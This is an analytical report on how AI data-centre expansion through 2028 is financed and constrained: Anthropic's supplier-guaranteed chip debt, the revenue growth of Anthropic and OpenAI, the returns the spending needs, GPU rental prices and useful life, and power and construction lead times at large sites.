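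This support does not remove all the risk. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings, and Google's guarantee takes effect only when each lease begins. The project's $3.2 billion of debt pays 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche.

### Who would lose if Anthropic stopped paying

If Anthropic defaulted on its chip lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Sale proceeds would go first to the A1 and A2 investors, and B investors would get only what was left. Broadcom would cover anything the A1 and A2 investors were still owed, up to $29 billion. The table shows the losses in billions of dollars, excluding unpaid interest, if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding.

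| Proceeds from selling the chips | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 investors lose | B investors lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 29 | 1 | 4.5 |

The actual amount at risk should be smaller, since Anthropic will start repaying the first loans before lenders release the last ones. The value of the chips is harder to predict. FactSet found that rents and second-hand prices for Nvidia chips launched three to six years ago were holding up, partly because computing power is scarce. But Anthropic would be most likely to default in a slump, when other owners would also be trying to sell or rent out chips and prices would be low.

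A default by Anthropic would matter for the data centres if it left Fluidstack unable to pay its rent. At Lake Mariner, Google could then pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that would go towards the debt. Google could use the building itself or find another tenant, so its loss would depend on demand at the time. If Anthropic failed before a building was finished, investors would have to rely on TeraWulf's promise to complete it.

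The losses would extend far beyond these loans. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing showed $417 billion of future compute and infrastructure leases. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX would lose revenue they are building capacity to earn, and Anthropic's shareholders, including Amazon and Google, would lose much of their investment. Outsiders would find it hard to add up each company's exposure. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that the details of the TPU debt alone are spread across four companies' filings.

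### Can supplier support keep up with the plans?

Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute. Investors provided nearly $50 billion for Anthropic when it was much smaller. Its revenue has since grown several times over, so lenders should be willing to finance larger projects. Forkast reports preliminary plans for a second, similar chip deal for another $36 billion.

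But most of the investors relied on a supplier's credit as well as Anthropic's. Only the B tranche, 9% of the total, had no supplier guarantee. The case is therefore good evidence that investors will lend against promises from Broadcom and Google, but much weaker evidence that they would lend similar sums to an AI developer alone.

Those promises would be hard to repeat for the 20 GW or more that Broadcom and its partners hope to support through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, 20 GW of chips would cost about $480 billion to $690 billion, depending on whether that deal equips all 1.43 GW of the data centres or only 1 GW. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share, its guarantees would total $400 billion to $580 billion, or four to six times the $100 billion of AI chip revenue it expects in 2027. Repayments would reduce the amount outstanding at any time, but later deals would still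 need a smaller guarantee, more guarantors, or lenders who trust the developers to repay without one.

Broadcom's exposure already seems to go beyond the first guarantee. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that pay Anthropic's chip rent and add interest to the balance instead of requiring cash. If Broadcom is the lender, as this suggests, it is now financing a customer directly. At 9% interest, a $42 billion balance would grow to about $65 billion in five years if Anthropic paid nothing back. Nvidia has also given $118 billion in guarantees.

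Suppliers also invest in their customers. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, while Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's own money can come back to it as sales. Even if Anthropic received the full $33 billion and spent it all at Amazon, that would cover only 30% of the minimum. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

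The more serious problem is that these sources of money could fail together. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would earn less, the chips that secure the loans would lose value, and Broadcom and Google would face claims on their guarantees while their own sales were falling. Rijo reports that Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. That money could therefore become unavailable just when Anthropic needed it most. Supplier guarantees protect investors well against the failure of one developer, but much less well against a slump across the industry.

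None of this contradicts Epoch AI's conclusion for the near term. Four of the five cloud companies owe about one year's EBITDA or less, and Google could absorb losses on $15 billion of data-centre loans. Financing looks adequate for most of the 2027 plans. The Anthropic case provides little evidence about 2028, when the deals would have to be many times larger.

### What would force cuts, and where first

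Higher interest rates alone would have a modest effect. Suppose rates on new loans rose by 2.75 percentage points, the gap between the A2 and B tranches. If the loans were repaid in equal yearly payments, those payments would rise about 8% on a five-year chip loan, because most of each payment repays principal. They would rise about 24% on a 20-year building loan. For a typical one-gigawatt site financed entirely with such loans, yearly payments would rise about 10%. Developers already paying high prices for scarce compute would probably accept that increase.

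A wider credit spread, the extra interest a company pays compared with a government, would matter mainly as a sign that lenders were about to withdraw. If they did, new projects without a guarantee from a strong company might not start. Specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave and companies that build single sites would have to cut back first, because they have no large advertising or software business to pay for construction. These firms are also among the buyers that Nvidia is relying on for nearly half of its data-centre sales.

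Oracle would come next. FactSet expects that a one-notch cut by Moody's, which would bring its rating level with S&P's, would probably push down the price of Oracle's bonds. A further one-notch cut by both agencies would make the bonds junk. Oracle plans to borrow about $20 billion in its fiscal year to May 2027 but expects to issue no more debt in calendar 2026, so the first real test of lenders' willingness should come between January and May 2027. If lenders refused or demanded much higher rates, Oracle could sell more shares, ask customers to prepay for more equipment, or slow construction. Slower construction would hurt OpenAI most, since its contract of more than $300 billion is equal to about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog.

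Credit downgrades would make borrowing more expensive for the four largest companies but not cut off their funding, so managers or shareholders would be more likely than lenders to force spending cuts. Amazon looks the most exposed, because it would have had to spend 20% less over the past year to bring its free cash flow up to zero. At third-quarter rates, Alphabet would have to cut spending by 18% and Meta by 6%. Microsoft has the most room. It returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the September quarter (Microsoft, *FY27 Q1*) and could stop buying back shares before it cut investment.

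Without any outside money, the five companies could still spend their operating cash flow, which would reach about $1.06 trillion in 2028 at the recent growth rate. If other buyers cut back in proportion, and compute per dollar grew 1.45-fold a year, the capacity added worldwide in 2028 would be about 11 months behind trend, compared with five months in the middle case.

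## Revenue from AI and the return the spending needs

Lenders and shareholders will fund the plans for 2027 and 2028 only if they expect AI to earn enough to pay for them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of about $131 billion, more than four times the figure at the start of the year. Anthropic accounted for about 70% of the increase. Growth has slowed since the summer.

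### The revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue, April–June 2026, $ billion | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| Revenue, July–September 2026, $ billion | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Growth on a year earlier | 12-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Operating loss, July–September, $ billion | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| Annualised revenue at the end of September, $ billion | 71 | 50 |
| Latest annualised revenue, $ billion | 81 (October 31) | 50 (end of November) |

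Anthropic's revenue rose 45% in one quarter, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). OpenAI's rose nearly 50%, according to Bloomberg and Wall Street Journal reports summarised in *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (凤凰网, 2026). The OpenAI figure comes from press reports because the company does not publish accounts.

Annualised revenue, or run rate, scales up a short recent period to a full year. Anthropic uses 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The company cautions that the figure is not a forecast and that no outsider has verified it. Its third-quarter run rates are consistent with its accounts, though. Booked revenue for the quarter, multiplied by four, is $68 billion, which falls between the run rates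 of $65 billion at the end of July and $71 billion at the end of September.

A fast-growing company's run rate is well above the revenue it books over the year. If OpenAI and Anthropic hold their latest pace through December, they will have booked a little under $90 billion in 2026, about a third less than their combined run rate. The figures also make Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, because when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

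You and Bye tracked the combined run rate to August 2026. The last row below extends their series.

| Period | Combined run rate, $ billion | Growth at an annual rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 2.1 to 6.5 | 3.1× |
| 2025 | 6.5 to 30 | 4.7× |
| January–March 2026 | 30 to 55 | 11× |
| April–July 2026 | 55 to 105 | 7× |
| August–October 2026 | 105 to 131 | 2.4× |

The growth rates for parts of 2026 are rough, because an error of a few weeks in a date changes them a lot. Growth has also been uneven. Anthropic's run rate rose by $6 billion over August and September, then by $10 billion in October alone. OpenAI's run rate stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and the company's quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

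You and Bye had suggested that the surge might be temporary. In their account, coding agents became good enough around the end of 2025 to attract a wave of new spending, much as ChatGPT did in 2023. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold that year before its growth slowed to threefold. The autumn figures fit that pattern, but three months is too short to confirm it. Revenue growth could accelerate again if agents become reliable at large projects or at office work other than programming.

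Anthropic is close to covering its costs. Its operating cash flow was $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra. It reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of financing instruments and used no cash.

Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter, but only $1.72 in the third. It attributes the drop mainly to the $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. If that explained the whole drop, Anthropic would have paid about 50% more for that compute than for its usual supply. OpenAI still spends more than twice what it earns, although its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109% in the quarter.

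### Cloud sales and the backlog

Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled from a year earlier, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit margin widened to 36.2%, Gerut reported. Much of that growth came from customers other than Anthropic. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute that quarter, and its original contract with SpaceX alone took about $3.75 billion of that. That left at most about $6 billion for Google, or 40% of Google Cloud's revenue increase. This estimate excludes any TPU systems Google sold for Anthropic's use.

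The backlog of contracted sales depends much more on the two developers. Their announced contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle come to about $960 billion, almost 11 times what they are likely to book in revenue this year. OpenAI's contract alone equals about 45% of Oracle's backlog. Yet the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The cloud companies' future sales therefore look more concentrated in a few developers than the use of AI compute is now.

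The large backlog mostly reflects OpenAI's and Anthropic's expectations of demand from their own customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic had promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That is about 36 times the roughly $10.8 billion that Anthropic's own customers had contracted to pay it as of June.

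Current use is better evidence of demand. Around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over 12 months, and about 250 had spent at least $10 million. Many can reduce their use or leave with little notice. Anthropic has responded by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments.

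Anthropic can meet its present commitments without growing as fast as it has. Payments due from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average $117 billion a year. At $1.72 to $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, it would need revenue of $200 billion to $245 billion a year, or 2.5 to 3 times October's run rate. To reach that level by mid-2029, around the middle of the period, revenue would have to grow 40% to 50% a year. New contracts would increase the revenue it needs.

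### How much revenue $1 trillion of spending needs

Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on AI data centres. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt site, servers and networking take about 63% of the up-front cost, so $630 billion goes on those and $370 billion on buildings, cooling and power equipment. The example below also assumes:

- a 20-year life for the buildings and power equipment
- running costs of $24 billion a year, in proportion to Epoch AI's $0.9 billion for a $38 billion site
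- a required return of 10% a year on the money not yet recovered
- the same revenue every year, starting as soon as the money is spent

The yearly charge that recovers a cost *C* over *n* years at a return *r* is

*C* × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

For equipment that lasts five years, this gives $166 billion a year. The buildings add $43 billion.

| Life of servers and networking | Equipment, $ billion a year | Buildings | Running costs | Revenue needed | Revenue needed at a 15% return |
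| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 253 | 43 | 24 | 320 | 359 |
| 5 years | 166 | 43 | 24 | 233 | 271 |
| 6 years | 145 | 43 | 24 | 212 | 249 |

Shortening the equipment's life from five years to three raises the revenue needed by 37%, while lengthening it to six lowers the requirement by only 9%. Overestimating chip life is therefore a more costly mistake for companies than underestimating it. The real requirement is also higher in the early years, because rents usually fall as chips age and a site earns nothing during construction.

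Data-centre owners must earn the $233 billion, and developers have other costs to cover, such as salaries. In the third quarter, Anthropic's total operating costs were 1.78 times its compute costs. OpenAI's were about 1.7 times, if it spent the $12.5 billion a quarter it had planned. At those ratios, AI customers would have to pay around $400 billion a year to support $1 trillion of data centres.

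The five largest cloud companies expect to spend about $2.1 trillion in 2026 and 2027, probably 60% to 80% of it on AI. By the same arithmetic, if the equipment lasts five years, those data centres would need roughly $490 billion to $700 billion a year from AI customers. Exponential View, a research publication that You and Bye cite, put the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year in August 2026.

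To reach the required level by late 2028, the market would have to grow roughly 1.5- to 1.75-fold a year, or 1.7- to 2-fold if equipment lasts three years. Both ranges are below the 2.4-fold pace of the latest three months, but a modest slowdown would leave growth short of the higher range. Some of the computing power will earn its return through better advertising and search, which reduces the amount AI customers must pay. Data centres that other companies are building, or that opened before 2026, increase that amount.

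### How long chips stay useful

Cloud companies choose the period over which they depreciate their servers, and a longer period raises the profits they currently report. The $630 billion in the example reduces annual profit by $105 billion if it is spread evenly over six years, and by $210 billion if it is spread over three.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how financial analysts criticised any cloud company that assumed a six-year useful life for its chips. The analysts argued that new chips do the same work more cheaply, so owners of old chips would have to cut their rents. Until late 2025, most of the industry expected rents for Nvidia's Hopper chips to fall as the newer Blackwell chips spread. Instead, demand for the H100, a Hopper chip, held steady and in many cases rose.

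| Date | H100 rent, $ an hour | Type of price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 4.70 to over 8 | market, after launch |
| 2024 | about 2 | market |
| October 2026 | 2.74 | actual transactions |
| October 2026 | 3.53 | median advertised price |

The early prices come from Latent Space's *$2 H100s* and the latest from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two sources cover different kinds of contract, so small differences in price mean little. But the H100 rented for less in 2024, when it was about a year old, than in 2026, when it was more than three, so supply and demand have affected its value more than its age has.

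An H100 rented all year at $2.74 an hour brings in about $24,000, around 70% of its share of the 2023 price of a complete server. A three-year life therefore looks too pessimistic for chips bought that year. The evidence for a six-year life is weaker, because no H100 is that old and current rents reflect a shortage. Chips bought in 2027 will also have to compete with the output of TSMC's and the memory makers' new factories.

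An owner can profitably keep an old chip running long after its rental price has dropped, especially when new chips are scarce. Epoch AI's site model implies running costs of roughly 15 cents an hour for an H100. But if a site has no spare power, it can make sense to retire old chips sooner, because they use power that better ones could use. A gigawatt of GB200s does about 1.7 times as much computing as a gigawatt of H100s.

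### Whether compute is still scarce

Developers were rationing compute in spring 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI was closing its video generator, Sora, as use of its coding assistant surged. Around the same time, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compared the tokens the world's chips could produce with the tokens customers might want.

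For supply, Epoch AI modelled how quickly Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model, and adjusted the result to match 111 real test runs. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The length of each request mattered enormously:

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Capacity, output tokens a second |
| --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
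| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

The demand estimate assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple do, which gave 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year, while token counts were growing about 10-fold, both at Google and across all providers.

The growth rates suggest a shortage, but its timing is uncertain. For requests with 25,000 tokens of input, demand would overtake supply in under five months at the top of the range and in about three years at the bottom. For the longest requests, typical of agents working on large projects, demand could already have exceeded supply, while the chips had ample capacity for short questions.

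The gap between growth in demand and growth in supply has probably narrowed since May. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November, faster than Epoch AI had assumed, and growth in demand may have slowed. In 2025 the two developers' revenue grew 4.7-fold while tokens grew about 10-fold, which suggests that revenue per token fell by about half. If it is still falling at that rate, revenue growth of 2.4-fold a year would mean that tokens are growing about fivefold, close to the growth in capacity. This estimate is loose because the revenue covers two companies and the tokens cover the whole market.

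Rental prices nevertheless show that compute remains scarce. The rise of about 30% in early 2026 has not reversed, and prices for newer chips seem to have risen much more. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) put Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% in 60 days. By November 28 the B200, a Blackwell chip, cost $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two figures may describe different contracts, so the true increase could be well below the apparent 133%. H100 and H200 prices also rose that week, while the B300's fell.

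OpenAI's price cuts are harder to reconcile with a severe compute shortage, because a company with no spare capacity would have little reason to make them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery partly to these cuts, which it describes as aggressive. OpenAI may have reduced the compute each answer needs, or secured more capacity than Anthropic did. The shortage now looks worst for buyers who need large amounts of compute at short notice.

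### Spending ahead of returns, or supply behind demand?

In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Benedict Evans doubts that the shortage will last or that developers will profit from it. He argues that the shortage in the first half of 2026 came from essentially one use, software development, and that $1 trillion or more of data-centre spending has yet to produce capacity. He expects AI models to become a commodity sold at low margins. OpenAI's losses and its flat revenue in October and November support his view, as does the small amount that Anthropic's customers have contracted to pay.

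Spending on AI for software engineering could still become very large. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 14 million software engineers use AI every day. At the prices Epoch used, they would spend $200 billion to $300 billion a year if they used as much AI as the average Meta employee, and about $1 trillion if they each spent the $300 a day that Apple reportedly allows some engineers. The higher estimate assumes a spending limit set by a rich company, which few employers could afford. But even the lower estimate exceeds the whole generative AI market today, so software engineering could support considerable growth before other uses have to contribute.

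S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found in March that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all reported more demand than they could serve, although market analysts could not yet connect the spending to appreciable returns. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said the company passes up opportunities because it lacks compute. Tunguz cites a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029. After Alphabet's October results, the analyst Luke Lango told clients that the company had enough customers and that its problem was how to pay for the investment.

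Google Cloud's margin is probably the best evidence that the spending is paying off. It widened as revenue doubled, when it should have shrunk if Google had grown by cutting prices or building far more than it could sell. Depreciation will rise as more of the capacity Google is paying for this year enters service, so the margin is a better test of past investment than of the plans for 2027.

Some other evidence for returns is weak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers who use its shopping assistant are 60% more likely to complete a purchase. But people who already intend to buy may be more likely to use the assistant, so the figure does not show how many sales the assistant caused.

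Supply appears to be limiting sales in 2026, since customers are paying more for old chips and suppliers are raising their margins. This is much weaker evidence about 2028, because a server bought in late 2027 has to earn its return until about 2032, and today's shortage will support its earnings for only the first part of that time. Evans's argument would be stronger if chip rents fell while developers' revenue was flat, but if revenue was growing fast, falling rents would mean that supply had caught up with demand.

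### How cheaper AI changes the demand for compute

More efficient models need less compute for each task, but they also make more tasks worth doing. Suppose an improvement halves the compute a task needs, and developers pass on the whole saving by halving the price. If use rises by 40%, total demand for compute falls by 30%. If use doubles, demand stays the same, and if it triples, demand rises by 50%. Developers' revenue changes by the same proportions.

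Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the recent pattern as a Jevons paradox, in which total spending on a resource rises as it becomes cheaper to use. The 2025 figures fit, since revenue rose more than fourfold even though revenue per token fell by about half. But models also improved that year, and customers would have bought more tokens even at an unchanged price, so it is unclear from the data how much of the growth came from lower prices alone.

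Demand for chips could depend as much on which models customers choose as on how efficient any one model is. Epoch AI estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. The world's roughly 30 million software engineers could use all of that capacity if each ran one to six agents on leading models continuously. If they ran the same number on efficient models, they would need only a small fraction of the chips, and other uses would have to absorb the rest.

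Epoch AI expects a compute shortage to push everyday users towards smaller models, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. This would free chips for customers who will pay for leading models, so total demand need not fall. Anthropic says agents use more compute than its other products, so a shift from chat to agents raises demand even as each token becomes cheaper.

Even if use of compute grows, the developers that have contracted to pay for it may not earn enough to cover their costs. If competition forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 20% and customers used no more, its revenue per dollar of compute would fall from $1.72 to $1.38, well below the roughly $1.78 it needs to cover its costs. Use would have to rise by 25% to restore the lost revenue, and that extra use would require more compute. Chip owners could then have full data centres while the developers renting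 them struggle to pay.

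## Power, construction and lead times

Electricity often takes longer to secure than funding or chips, so a company that has raised the money and ordered the chips can still wait years for computing power. At Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, twelve tent-like data halls looked finished by the end of August 2026 but had no power, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. Six were due to start in November, when their gas plant would be ready. The other six will probably wait until mid-2028 for another gas plant, almost two years after they looked finished.

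### From bare land to working chips

A developer has to find a site, secure power and permits, construct the buildings, and install cooling, electrical equipment and chips. Much of this work overlaps, so the slowest stage determines the opening date.

| Stage | Typical time |
| --- | --- |
| New grid infrastructure | 5–15 years |
| Large on-site power plant | 2–3 years |
| Construction, once permits are in hand | 18–24 months |
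| From finished roof to working chips | about 5 months |
| Delivery of chips | about 6 months |

The grid figure comes from Mercer's *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (2026), and the construction figure from Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). The other figures are Epoch AI estimates. Permitting varies too much by location to give a typical figure. Developers often apply in several regions at once and build only on the best site.

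A site near an existing substation can start much sooner than the grid figure suggests. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows that the first two buildings at Abilene, Texas, could run on a 200-megawatt substation from 2022. Builders began clearing land in May 2024, the first building was running 16 months later, and all eight were probably running by November 2026, after 29 months.

Shortages of equipment and labour are the most common causes of delay, according to Goldman Sachs. But the longest waits at the sites Epoch AI tracks are for electricity. Three buildings at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana were complete by September 2026, yet Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* forecasts no computing there until two gas plants open at the end of 2028.

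### How much power the plans need

One rough way to convert the spending plans into gigawatts of IT power is to divide the spending by the cost per gigawatt. If 80% of the $1.3 trillion that the five largest cloud companies may spend in 2027 goes to AI, and a gigawatt of Rubin systems costs $53 billion, those companies could equip about 20 GW. If they account for two thirds of all AI building, the worldwide total would be about 29 GW.

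Power needs can also be estimated from the computing capacity added. Epoch AI's site estimates imply that a gigawatt of Rubin systems provides about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If compute per dollar improves at the middle rate, the world would add 77 million H100-equivalents in 2027, which would need 31 GW at that ratio.

| Power needed for new AI capacity, GW | 2027 | 2028, middle case |
| --- | --- | --- |
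| IT power, from spending | 29 | 36 |
| IT power, from computing power | 31 | 56 |
| Whole-site power (1.3 times IT power) | 38–40 | 47–73 |
| US part, if it is three quarters | 28–30 | 35–55 |

The higher estimate for 2028 assumes chips will be no more energy-efficient than Rubin chips, so it is probably too high. The 2027 figures are probably too low, because many of the chips will still be Blackwells, which need about twice as much power for the same amount of computing.

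Forecasts of new US data-centre capacity vary widely. Goldman Sachs expects 36.3 GW to be added in 2027, up from 8.5 GW in 2025, counting data centres of all kinds. It also expects only about half the capacity scheduled two years ahead to open on time. Its totals seem to allow for these delays already, since its 13.6 GW for 2026 is almost exactly the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW it expected after allowing for delays. If the 2027 total does not allow for them, only about 18 GW will open that year, far less than AI alone would need.

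The grid will not supply all the power that AI data centres need. S&P Global (2026) expects grid power for US data centres, including cryptocurrency mines, to rise from 64.4 GW in 2025 to 183.2 GW in 2030. At a constant annual growth rate, this would add about 19 GW in 2027 and 23 GW in 2028. Even if AI data centres took all of that new grid power, they would need roughly 22 to 44 GW more over the two years.

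In late 2025, Morgan Stanley estimated that the US would be 44 GW short of power through 2028, or about 13 GW short after counting the ways developers could get around the grid queue (*Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power*). Those workarounds would therefore provide about 31 GW, enough for the lower half of the 22–44 GW range. The bank has since raised its estimate of the shortage before workarounds to 49 GW (*Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck*). Power looks adequate for most of the 2027 plans and a cautious version of the 2028 plans, but not for the high case.

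A data centre with a grid connection still needs enough generation to supply it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, warned that demand could outpace supply in large parts of the US as early as 2028 (Microgrid Knowledge, *NERC Warns of 2028 Capacity Shortfalls*, 2026). But *A preliminary review of seasonal capacity supply* (Brooks, 2026) found that NERC assumes less new generation than other forecasts do, so the risk may be smaller in some regions. Goldman Sachs expects power supply in the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest markets to be so tight that some data centres may be turned away. Texas and Georgia have more new generation on the way.

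Outside the United States, the evidence is mostly about individual projects. OpenAI's partners plan to expand Stargate UAE about eightfold during 2027, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The Stargate group has halted planned sites in the UK and Norway, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*.

In China, chips limit how much computing power a data center gets from each megawatt. Huawei's Horinger site gets about 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. SpaceX's Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing power per megawatt.

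### What an earlier study expected

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether power, chips, data or communication delays would stop training compute from growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2×10^29 operations would probably be feasible by then, and that power was likely to limit growth first, followed by chip manufacturing.

The study's forecasts of power supply were much too low. It expected US data centre capacity to grow about 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030, but Goldman Sachs now expects roughly 95 GW by the end of 2027. The study also estimated that only about 30 GW would be available for AI in the US in 2030. A later report by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI raised that estimate to more than 50 GW, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.

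Global AI data center capacity has probably already passed 30 GW. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026 had 15.7 GW of IT power, and the slightly smaller set it tracked in September held about 44% of global AI compute.

Evidence so far supports the study's range of 1 to 5 GW for a single campus by 2030. Three sites passed 1 GW of whole-site power in 2026, and the largest site with a dated plan should draw around 3 GW in 2028. The study's ranking of power ahead of chips as a constraint is more doubtful. Nvidia expects chip supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, so chips may be as scarce as power in 2027.

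### Ways round the grid queue

About a third of planned US data centres would generate power on site, mostly from gas, according to a study by the research firm Cleanview (described in E&E News, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). At least three of the seven US Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants, which Epoch AI expects to save time but raise costs (*OpenAI Stargate*, 2026).

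Developers can easily afford to pay more for electricity. It makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of a typical one-gigawatt site, so doubling its price would add about $0.6 billion a year. By comparison, leaving $14 billion of finished buildings and power equipment idle for a year would cost about $1.8 billion, excluding lost revenue.

SpaceX's xAI unit has gone furthest with this approach. It installed gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner, and added a large battery facility. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the first chips were running less than eight months after land clearing began, and that the site had 946 megawatts of IT power within 16 months.

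Meta was slower at Prometheus. Ten turbines stood beside its buildings in March 2026, but the first clear evidence that the plant was running came from infrared drone video in August. Besides turbines, a gas plant needs a fuel supply, electrical equipment, permits and skilled workers, and a shortage of any of these can delay it.

Batteries can power a site through short peaks in demand and smooth the sudden swings in power use that AI chips cause. They don't generate electricity, so they help most where the grid has spare power for much of the day but not at its busiest hours.

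If a data centre agrees to draw less power when the grid is under strain, the utility can connect it before building enough capacity for the worst hours of the year. Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that developers are increasingly willing to accept this kind of flexible use.

A one-gigawatt site costs about $1 million an hour to own and run, so shutting down completely for 100 hours a year would waste about $100 million, which is little compared with the cost of a year's delay. Such shutdowns suit training runs, which can pause, better than services that customers expect to respond immediately. They don't help where the grid is short of power for most of the year.

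A Bloom Energy survey suggests that demand for these alternatives will last. Utilities expect to deliver power about two years later than cloud companies expect to receive it, according to Energy Central's *The 2026 Data Center Power Report* (2026). Bloom sells on-site power equipment, so it has an interest in that result.

### What the largest sites should reach by 2028

The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates for seven large sites. About 80% of Epoch's IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

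| Site | Latest IT power, MW | Planned, MW | Expected | Computing power then, million H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | 2,263 | May 2028 | 4.5 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 1,925 | March 2028 | 1.7 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 0 | 1,750 | end of 2028 | 4.6 |
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,531 | February 2027 | 1.8 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0 | 1,133 | November 2027 | 2.3 |
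| Meta Hyperion | 0 | 1,117 | end of 2028 | 2.8 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 1,022 | July 2028 | 1.2 |

If all seven sites open on schedule, they will add about 7.4 GW of IT power by the end of 2028, roughly a tenth of what the world would need in 2027 and 2028 combined. Most of the growth has to come from smaller sites or sites that Epoch AI does not track.

These plans also fall well short of the trend for the largest single data centre. If that trend of 3.3 times a year continued, the largest site would have about 17 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, nearly four times what Fairwater Wisconsin or Stargate New Mexico is expected to have. A site that breaks ground now is unlikely to close the gap, because it would have only two years to reach that size.

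Some of the plans are less certain than their dates suggest. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* found a request for 616 megawatts of grid power, which matches the site's first phase, but the full plan would need more than twice that. Meta has announced 5 GW of IT capacity for the Hyperion campus, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, but Epoch AI can give dates for only about 2 GW of it, due by the end of 2029.

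### Announced dates and actual ones

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of whole-site power. The last column below is based on Epoch's later estimates of IT power, plus its usual allowance for cooling and electrical losses.

| Site | Forecast | Outcome or latest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | February 2026 | by June 2026 |
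| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | still below in November 2026 |
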